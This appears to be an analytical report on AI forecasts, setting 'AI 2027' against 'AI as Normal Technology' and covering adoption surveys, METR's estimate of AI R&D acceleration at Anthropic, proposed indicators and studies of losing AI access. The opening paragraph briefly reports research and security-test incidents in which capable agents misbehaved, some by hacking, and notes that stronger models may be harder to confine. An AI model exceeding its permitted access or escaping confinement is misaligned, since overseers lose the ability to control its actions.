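Most of these agents were in research or security tests, some of which called for hacking, so the incidents don't show how often an ordinary shopping agent would misbehave. But the incidents involved some of the most capable systems in the world, supervised by the companies that built them. Better models may make fewer booking mistakes but be harder to confine, so delegating to them won't necessarily be safer.

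### How far delegation has moved

Most people still use AI for advice in everyday life. A small number let it act with their approval, and there is little evidence that many let it spend money or make commitments without approval. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports similar caution in a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, who came from an online panel that was not a random sample. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that using AI seemed to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge, which could lead some of them to delegate more than they should.

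Software development has gone much further. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least 16, too many for anyone to watch closely. Even so, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that when METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, staff there said research still advanced mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous work.

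Developers can test code automatically, keep every earlier version and often undo a bad change within minutes, but few household errands are as easy to check and reverse. US airlines must let customers cancel a booking without charge within 24 hours or hold the fare for that long, but only if the flight is at least a week away. A traveller could let an agent book next month's holiday and correct a mistake the next morning, but a mistake on a flight leaving the next day could be impossible to fix in time.

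## The rival forecasts for the next decade

The best-known fast and slow forecasts for the next decade both appeared in April 2025. "AI 2027", the fast one, depends on how much AI speeds up research inside AI companies, which hand more of their own work to AI than most employers do. "AI as Normal Technology", the slow one, depends on how quickly everyone else adopts AI.

### The fast view

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicts that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. It presents this forecast as a detailed story with two endings, one in which AI companies keep racing and one in which they slow down. Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as that much detail allowed. They considered 2027 the single most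 likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Their median dates, by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, were later.

The argument runs in four steps:

1. AI automates coding. The authors call this milestone the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
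2. AI automates AI research. With a Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without it.
3. AI improves itself. Each generation designs a better one, faster than people could, until AI outperforms top experts at virtually every mental task. This is recursive self-improvement.
4. Ordinary barriers stop holding. AI that capable could redesign a company's outdated systems, design robots, or help persuade officials to change the rules.

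Household adoption barely matters to the first three steps. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, names AI companies, governments and armed forces as the most important adopters. An AI company faces little regulation and knows its own products well, so it can immediately use a new model to help develop the next one.

### How the dates have moved

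The authors have changed their dates several times, in both directions. The milestones in this table differ, so the rows are not directly comparable.

| Forecast made | Forecasters | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen | AGI | Medians of 2028, 2031 and 2031 |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen | AGI | Medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
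| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Lifland, Kokotajlo and four colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |

The April 2026 row comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The two later forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) describes a simple way to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The method defines uplift, u, as how many times faster AI makes a company's engineers at coding, and assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months, so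 the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR experiment, and using that value moves the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's employees put their own uplift at about 4 on average, which gives autumn 2027. Their answers deserve some suspicion, because the programmers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

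Two other methods, based on METR's time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement somewhat reassuring. But the forecasters chose the inputs themselves, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted their existing views.

In the same update they graded *AI 2027* and found that events were moving 70 to 90% as fast as in the story. The scenario had China's government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen. It also had the leading American company well protected against criminal hackers and disloyal staff, a standard they don't think Anthropic or OpenAI has reached. Their largest numerical error was in forecasting public attention to AI.

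By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues thought AI was speeding up its own development faster than in their story. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

### The slow view

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many steps separate a more capable model from any effect on society, and that each step has its own speed limit.

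*Invention* is the first. Researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks, the basis of modern AI, for decades. Some knowledge also requires experiments on people, such as drug trials, and society won't let companies expand these without limit.

*Products* come next. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars have taken more than two decades to develop because they had to learn partly on real roads, where mistakes can kill.

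Adoption is slowest where errors cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. One newer tool, for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Institutions can be even slower to change. In their guide to the debate, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks.

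Finally, they expect people to keep control of AI through audits, monitoring and limits on what it can access, and they think much future work will consist of supervising it. This forecast is partly a recommendation, because a company could give an agent full control of its purchasing, but they think it generally shouldn't.

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, forecasts continued improvement in AI but gives no date for a transformed world. When the *AI 2027* team asked what 2027 would look like, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would look much like 2025. In an Asterisk article written with that team, they added that people would still outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

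### Objections and replies

The *AI 2027* team thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor have studied the slowest adopters, and that the most eager ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital had to buy the sepsis tool, connect it to patient records and train its staff, but a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

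Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures are a poor guide to what people do with the tools. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that, almost a year after OpenAI released its slower "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day.

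The surveys since then partly support each side. Many employees started using AI without waiting for their employers, as those who forecast rapid change expected. Yet AI assisted only about 6% of American work hours in spring 2026, so most people who took it up did not change much of what they do. Use of thinking models, however, rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, which shows that a company can very quickly remove some barriers to adoption in its own product.

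Driverless cars also divide the two camps. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent developing driverless cars may reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns from data. That is a fair point, but even cars that learned quickly would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles to prove they were safe. Authorities license a teenager after a short test because they have a century of experience with human drivers.

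Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection to the fast view is that self-improvement changes only the AI, while the obstacles to using it lie elsewhere. Rewriting its own code doesn't give a model customers, a licence or access to hospital records. The AI Futures Project answers that superintelligent AI could influence the people who control those things, for example by helping officials reduce bureaucracy.

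This answer works better for some obstacles than for others. AI could plausibly draft a new liability law, redesign a stock system or make a persuasive case to a minister. But researchers in the Swedish breast-screening trial had to wait for cancers to appear between screening rounds, and no amount of intelligence would have made them appear sooner. A government could accept less evidence, but that decision would still depend on politics.

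### What the two sides agreed on

In a joint article in November 2025, the two camps agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, which they defined as systems that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well, faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expected that automating one task would mostly move people to another. They also agreed that strong AGI within the decade would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory could build it without long experience of the real world.

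Both sides thought AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unreliable at everyday errands at the end of 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably follow human values, and that today's systems should not control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

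One of these agreements no longer holds. In 2025 the rival forecasters all thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would look basically the same at the start of that year. *AI 2027* accepted this "only barely", and by November 2026 no longer accepted it because of new evidence about whether AI is speeding up its own development.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

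In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. Such an index measures who does the work, so it could rise a lot without research going much faster.

Until November, Anthropic had not reported a sustained doubling of its pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the company estimated in its system card (technical report) for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before.

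The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company examining internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

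The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main measurement behind this. Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the change. It guessed AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

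There are good reasons for caution:

- The score covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate broader improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.
- Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.
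- Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it could help competitors to speed up too.
- Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR relies on Anthropic's cooperation for its access, which critics see as a weakness in a supposed check on the company.

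Outsiders also can't reproduce the result from public models. Mowshowitz says that someone who looked only at those models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included.

Still, METR had less reason than Anthropic's staff to exaggerate. The employees claimed that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Most likely, AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic meaningfully, and nobody outside the company can say precisely how much.

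That is some way from recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. For the third step of the fast argument to hold, each improvement must make the next one come sooner, even as the easy ideas run out.

A simple calculation shows why the strength of this feedback matters. Suppose AI now takes 12 months to double in capability, on whatever scale researchers use:

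- If each doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, the first five take about 40 months. The total can never exceed 12/(1 − 0.8), or 60 months, however many doublings follow. Real progress would hit some physical limit first, but it would be explosive until then.
- If each doubling takes 110% as long as the one before, the first five take 73 months and progress keeps slowing, even if AI does all the research.

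One year of faster progress can't settle which case applies. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it has no confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the visit.

Lifland and his *AI 2027* colleagues drew a much bolder conclusion, calculating from METR's estimates that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Their simple extrapolations put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028, and the full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027. Most of these results depend on the same few measurements from inside Anthropic, so they provide little independent confirmation. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz,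 who also worries about rapid progress, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Even if the early date is right, it is for when the technology is invented, not when it is widely used. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The evidence from Anthropic should make anyone who shares their view somewhat less sure of it.

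### What a panel of experts expects

Most forecasters belong to neither camp. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a large group of them through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which also includes members of the public and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records. The panel's 339 experts come from industry, universities and policy, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which Narayanan co-wrote.

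LEAP's median expert expected AI to assist 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in November 2024. The experts also expected that by 2030 driverless cars would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips and 15% of adults would use AI for companionship every day. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a forecast of 30% for daily companionship use by 2040.

The driverless forecast looks ambitious. If Americans take, say, 2 billion ride-hailing trips in 2030, a 20% share would be 400 million, about 15 times the 26 million a year that Waymo was providing in 2026. Ridership would have to double roughly every year to reach that. At Waymo's recent 50% annual growth in California, it would grow only fivefold by 2030, although other companies could provide some of the remaining trips.

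Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship may depend on how the question is worded. Wladawsky-Berger gives a starting level of 6% of adults, while Pew found in 2026 that 4% used chatbots for companionship at all. Neither figure measures daily use, so reaching 15% could require a larger increase than it appears to.

The forecast for work hours can be extended to 2036 with the logistic formula, which tracks the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

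- At 4.1% in November 2024, the logarithm is −3.15.
- At 18% at the end of 2030, it is −1.52. The rise of 1.64 over 6.1 years gives r of about 0.27 a year.
- At 50%, it is 0. The remaining 1.52 takes 1.52/0.27, or about 5.6 years.

AI would therefore assist half of all work hours around mid-2036. The same curve gives about 6% for spring 2026, when the surveys found 6.3%, so the experts were essentially predicting that the recent trend would continue.

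Other values for 2030 change the date considerably:

| Share of work hours assisted at the end of 2030 | r per year | Half of work hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | Early 2045 |
| 18% | 0.27 | Mid-2036 |
| 30% | 0.38 | Early 2033 |

This range is not extreme. Traders in a play-money market on the same question, *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, put the chance of a share below 10% at about 15%, and the chance of a share above 30% at about 43%. There had been very little trading, so these odds are only a rough sign of how uncertain the number is.

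The extension also assumes that AI could eventually assist every hour of work, including those of nurses and roofers. If the ceiling were 60%, the same two points would put the halfway mark in 2039.

An accountant can spend the afternoon checking figures with a chat assistant and still make every decision, so AI use in half of all working hours would not mean that AI ran half of the economy. Reaching 50% would meet the depth threshold for the weak reading of "dominate", but only at work.

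The panel differs much more from *AI 2027* on AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

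Those dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't happen this century. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and somewhat less by 2036. The result is approximate, because medians from separate questions don't combine exactly. The experts answered in April and May, half a year before METR's report, and some would probably give earlier dates now.

On average, they gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI's effects would be comparable to those of electricity, and another 35% chance that the effects would be greater, on the scale of farming or even the rise of humans.

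### The forecasters' records

Kokotajlo has one of the longer forecasting records. Narayanan and Kapoor call the predictions about technology in his 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, "eerily accurate". He has conceded that its predictions about the effects on society were mostly wrong, even in direction. The August grading of *AI 2027* showed a milder version of the same pattern. The technology was close to schedule, but public attention and China's response lagged behind.

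His group deserves credit for publishing its errors and for changing its dates in both directions. But its forecasts have moved by years when one report appeared, so the latest date could easily move again. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2035 within seven months of the scenario's publication, and a year later he thought AI able to do all white-collar work might arrive before 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts are harder to score because they include few dates. They say detailed scenarios make sense only to people who already accept the other side's assumptions. That position is defensible, but it also makes their view hard to prove wrong. Their 2025 guide described AI researchers as nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, a claim that looks less secure after METR's report.

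Their prediction that the risk of serious errors slows adoption has been more accurate. It fits driverless cars and also radiology, where Hinton's forecast failed. Robodebt is a counterexample, since the government adopted it quickly and its serious errors at first harmed only the people who received the letters. Fear of mistakes seems to slow adoption mainly when the mistakes would harm the adopter.

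LEAP is too young for a full assessment, but its experts have already underestimated the technology once. In the spring of 2026 they predicted that the best model at the end of the year would complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. The panel has been closer so far on everyday use. Its forecast of 8% of work hours in 2027 is near the trend from the 6.3% recorded in spring 2026, though the 5.3% that Harvard University reported for August would make the forecast a little too high.

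## What evidence would count for or against

In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. They reported in a joint Asterisk article that, to their surprise, they found none, even though they disagree widely about the 2030s. Most news about AI is therefore likely to fit both forecasts. The seven cases suggest where to look for exceptions.

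### What the fast cases had in common

| Case | Can a person adopt alone? | Who pays for errors? | Who must approve? | New hardware? | Must work change? | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric factories | No, only the owner can | The owner | The owner | Motors, then often new buildings | Yes, for the main gains | Slow |
| Smartphones and feeds | Yes | The user, usually with a few wasted seconds | Nobody | A phone | No | Fast |
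| Driverless cars | Only where a company offers rides | Riders, other road users and the company | State regulators | A fleet of cars | Yes, for the company | Slow |
| Radiology AI | No, the hospital buys it | Patients, doctors and hospitals | The FDA, the hospital and usually a radiologist | Little | Yes | Many tools, little delegation |
| Robodebt | No, and nobody could refuse | The people it assessed | Ministers and the agency itself | None | Very little | Fast |
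| Chat assistants | Yes | Mostly the user | Nobody, outside some workplaces | None | Not for simple questions | Fast reach, low depth |
| AI agents | Often | The user, and sometimes strangers | The user, and often a bank or shop | None | Yes, for large gains | Fast in software, slow elsewhere |

Smartphones, feeds and chat assistants spread fastest among the public. A person could start using them alone, without anyone's approval, and mistakes usually did little harm. Radiology met none of these conditions.

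The need for new hardware mattered less to how quickly a technology spread. Smartphones required people to buy a new device, yet most American adults did so within a few years. Radiology AI works on images that hospitals already take, but that did little to speed up automated diagnosis. Freedom from regulation wasn't enough to bring quick benefits. American factory owners could install electric motors without approval, but the full benefit took decades because factories had to be reorganized around them.

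Robodebt is the clearest exception, because it spread quickly despite serious errors. The agency that wanted the system could approve it, and the errors harmed people outside the agency.

Coding agents are a different kind of exception to the pattern. They spread quickly through software companies even though a bad change can be expensive and the work needs reorganising. Errors in code are relatively easy to catch and undo. The table leaves out this condition, but it may matter as much as the five it includes.

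Seven well-known cases can't establish a general law. Most of the fast ones also involved little delegation, so it is hard to tell whether chat assistants spread quickly because they met the conditions or because they left decisions to the user. But the comparison suggests watching who has to approve AI decisions and who bears the losses when they are wrong, since changes in either could come before a rise in use.

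### When evidence separates the forecasts

Evidence favours a forecast only if it was more likely under that forecast than under its rival. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × P(E | fast) / P(E | slow)

Here P(E | fast) is the chance of seeing the evidence E if the fast view is true, and P(E | slow) is the chance if the slow view is true. Suppose someone gives the fast view a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9, and then sees evidence that is four times more likely if the fast view is true. The odds become 4 to 9, and the probability becomes 4/13, or about 31%. In this illustrative example, fairly strong evidence roughly triples the probability of the fast view, but the slow view is still more likely.

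Missing evidence counts too if there was a deadline. Without one, a forecaster can always say the evidence is still coming. Suppose the same evidence had a 60% chance of appearing by 2028 under the fast view and a 15% chance under the slow one. If it doesn't appear, the odds of the fast view are multiplied by 0.40/0.85, or about 0.47, and its probability falls from 10% to about 5%.

A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise the probability from 31% to 64%. But much of the evidence about AI isn't independent. *AI 2027* based its November dates largely on METR's estimate for Anthropic, so treating the two as independent would count the same facts twice.

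Record sign-ups would be only weak evidence for the fast view. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and another product could easily beat that. If such a record had a 90% chance under the fast view and 85% under the slow one, seeing it would raise a 10% probability of the fast view to 10.5%. Rapid sign-ups are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is about what people and institutions do afterwards.

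Weak productivity growth is also consistent with both views. It fits the slow view because organisations take decades to change, and it can fit the fast view because, on that view, the dramatic effects begin only after AI automates AI research. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that today's adoption and productivity figures "cut both ways". They think the dispute over how quickly AI will spread may stay open until much more capable systems meet real obstacles. Language models largely drafted this RAND report under human direction.

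Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising AI, so a steep rise in unsupervised decisions would count against their view, whatever happened to productivity. Productivity data will also become more informative with time. If AI could do all white-collar work by 2028 and productivity growth were still ordinary in 2031, that would be strong evidence against a fast timeline.

### Nine indicators and their thresholds

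The thresholds below are this report's own judgements, not published forecasts, and neither side has endorsed them. Each date means the end of that year. A value between the slow and fast thresholds supports neither side.

| Indicator | 2026 baseline | Slow view, 2028 | Fast view, 2028 | Slow view, 2031 | Fast view, 2031 | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach: US adults who use a chatbot daily | 24% | Under 35% | Over 55% | Under 45% | Over 75% | Pew Research Center |
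| Depth: US work hours that AI assists | 6.3% | Under 9% | Over 18% | Under 18% | Over 40% | Bick, Blandin and Deming |
| Delegation: card payments by agents without approval of each one | Close to zero | Under 0.1% | Over 1% | Under 1% | Over 10% | Nobody yet, though card networks could |
| Delegation: code changes that no human reviews | Almost a third, at one company | Under 45% | Over 75% | Under 60% | Over 90% | Nobody regularly, only occasional studies |
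| Delegation: US rules on medical sign-off | Eye screening can go ahead without a doctor's reading; no generative AI device has authorisation | No generative AI device may diagnose alone | At least one may | Only single-disease tools may | General diagnosis or prescribing | The FDA |
| Delegation: malpractice cover for diagnosis without a doctor | Insurers reluctant, with cover for one eye-screening tool | Special arrangements only | Several large insurers offer standard cover | Cover for narrow tools only | Costs no more than cover for a doctor | State regulators, in some insurers' filings |
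| Delegation and reach: driverless share of US ride-hailing trips | Roughly 1% | Under 3% | Over 6% | Under 10% | Over 40% | California regulators; Waymo, irregularly |
| Dependence: work lost in the first month without any AI | Unknown | Under 10% | Over 25% | Under 15% | Over 50% | Researchers, after bans and outages |
| AI research: pace of progress at a leading company, compared with 2024–25 | About 2 times | Under 3 times | Over 5 times | Under 3 times | Over 10 times | METR, when a company gives it access |

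The thresholds for work hours lie on either side of the LEAP experts' forecast. The curve through their 18% forecast for 2030 gives about 11% at the end of 2028 and 22% at the end of 2031. A result near those figures would support the panel's central forecast over the views of either camp.

The driverless baseline assumes that Americans take about two billion ride-hailing trips a year. Waymo's share would reach about 3% by late 2028 if its rides grew by 50% a year, as they recently did in California, and about 6% if they doubled every 11 months, as they did nationally up to March 2026. The gap between those paths is small in 2028 and very large by 2031, so Waymo's share in 2031 will be much more informative.

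Work hours will become harder to interpret if agents improve. Survey respondents report how long they used AI, so work an agent does overnight while its owner sleeps isn't counted. A company could hand far more work to agents while its assisted hours stayed flat or fell. The two rows on payments and unreviewed code are partly meant to capture this, but no one publishes regular data on either. Visa and Mastercard could fill much of the payments gap by reporting how many agent payments a person approved.

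Changes in law and insurance are rare, but each would be strong evidence. A regulator that removes a required human decision accepts blame if patients suffer, and an insurer that covers automated diagnosis could lose money if the software is bad. Neither has to take that risk just because a new model is popular. The rows aren't independent, however, since insurers would probably follow a regulator's decision, and a single authorisation could change both.

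The final row is about invention rather than everyday life, but the rest of the fast argument depends on it. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or independently completes software projects lasting several weeks. They also warn that companies may need the extra help just to keep up their current pace, so the table uses the speed of progress instead of the share of work AI does.

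They advise against letting any single indicator trigger policy automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically.

### Measuring dependence by taking AI away

The Facebook experiment suggests that people are bad at judging whether they could manage without AI, so comparing what they produce before, during and after an interruption in access is a better method than surveying them. Researchers usually add a comparison group that kept its access. If output fell from 100 to 95 in the affected group and rose from 100 to 101 in the other, the estimated effect would be a loss of 6, assuming the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way.

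Italy provided the first large test when its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the start of April 2023, then lifted the ban four weeks later. An early analysis, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), found that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days of the ban. That figure counted only releases, which are rare, by users who listed an employer or other organisation. Those users' total activity did not fall significantly.

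The economists have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which compares more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. They found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian output, although Italian developers closed fewer issues (reported bugs and requests). Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days of the ban. ChatGPT may have been distracting them or giving them faulty code that they were slow to spot.

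*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same four-week ban over a longer period, from eight weeks before it began to four weeks after it ended. Among 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal, losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4% and use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Novices lost the most productivity, the opposite of what the shorter study implied. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to capture work that moves through design, coding, testing and feedback. That could explain why only their study found a loss, but it explains less well why novices did better at first. The two studies also measured output differently.

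Neither study identified who had been using ChatGPT. If only a quarter of Italian developers had relied on it and the rest were unaffected, an average loss of 6.4% would mean an average loss of about 26% among users. Italians could also get around the block with a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, and GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, kept working. The studies measured the effect of losing one chatbot, a few months after its release, while others were still available in Italy.

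Investors seem to have expected more damage. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in Italian firms more exposed to the technology underperformed those in less exposed firms by around 9% during the ban. Share prices reflect expectations about years of profits and regulation, so the gap doesn't measure lost work.

A more recent interruption shows how much having a substitute matters. In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, for 19 days. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers who had used Fable and 8,908 who had stayed with an older model, Opus 4.8. Most of the Fable users moved to Opus 4.8, and their work hardly changed. The share of their pull requests merged within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher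 with Fable than without it (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). After access returned, only 27% of their pull requests named Fable.

Those developers didn't depend on Fable 5, but they got it only three days before the suspension. They also never had to work without AI, so they may have depended heavily on AI in general even if they could easily replace any one model.

Outages at AI providers suggest that people may need AI to build something but not to keep it running. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compares 5,868 outages at 30 providers with automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both new trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing a new program fell to about 67% of its usual level. It was still at 66% two days later, then rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept up their arbitrage trading,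 which profits from price differences. The rebound suggests that the outages mostly delayed work rather than prevented it, although the blockchain doesn't record which traders used AI tools.

Small investors also trade less during ChatGPT outages. Their trading volume falls by 5.6%, according to *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026). Singapore Management University describes a study that found a fall of roughly 10% in overall trading, and compares this with the 3 to 7% drop in turnover on the first full day of a power cut affecting 0.5% of US electricity customers. Losing electricity was probably far worse for each person affected, because the power cut reached only one customer in 200, while the outage could affect every ChatGPT user at once. The larger fall in trading therefore doesn't show that AI is more essential than electricity.

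Measures of output also miss some of what people lose and gain when they stop using AI. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to go four working days without language models. They put off tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and hesitated to bother colleagues with questions. Some also found that they understood their work better, or that a person gave more useful help than the software. One student said she would not have taken part if she'd had a coding assignment that week. A voluntary study like this probably misses people when they depend on AI most, much as the Facebook experiment missed those who wanted the highest payments.

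Heavy use can reduce dependence if people learn from it. In a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which Wu cites, customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it stopped working. All participants in the Korean study, by contrast, said that language models had held back their skills. The customer-support result is stronger evidence because it rests on measured work. But support staff answer similar questions every day, and a programmer who copies code without reading it may learn much less.

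The table's dependence row needs a harder test than any of these. People known to use AI services would lose access to all of them for several weeks while a similar group kept access, and someone outside the experiment would judge the work. An employer could run this test in a single department. But it wouldn't measure how much a whole society depends on AI, because the department could still buy from suppliers and ask for help from colleagues who had AI.

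### How to avoid misreading the results

A change in a survey's wording can look like a change in behaviour, as it could in Epoch AI's October 2026 poll. Small movements mean little even when the questions stay the same. With about 2,000 adults in each poll, the share giving a particular answer can easily move from 20% by two points between months by chance.

Combining two surveys into one trend line is even riskier. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) points out that McKinsey counts organisations using AI in at least one business function, while Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, counts enterprises with ten or more employees. A chart that switched from one survey to the other could show a jump in AI adoption that never happened.

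Company reports need careful reading because the companies choose what to measure and when to publish it. Sarma and colleagues note that AI laboratories hold the best data on AI's role in AI research and have reasons to emphasise its contribution. A report can also understate that contribution, as METR thought Anthropic's August risk report did. Outside checks are therefore more useful than correcting for an expected bias.

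Benchmark results are easy to mistake for evidence of everyday use. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median LEAP expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Reaching that level in 2028 would do little to show which of the two camps is right, since both already accept that AI may soon match experts on most existing tests.

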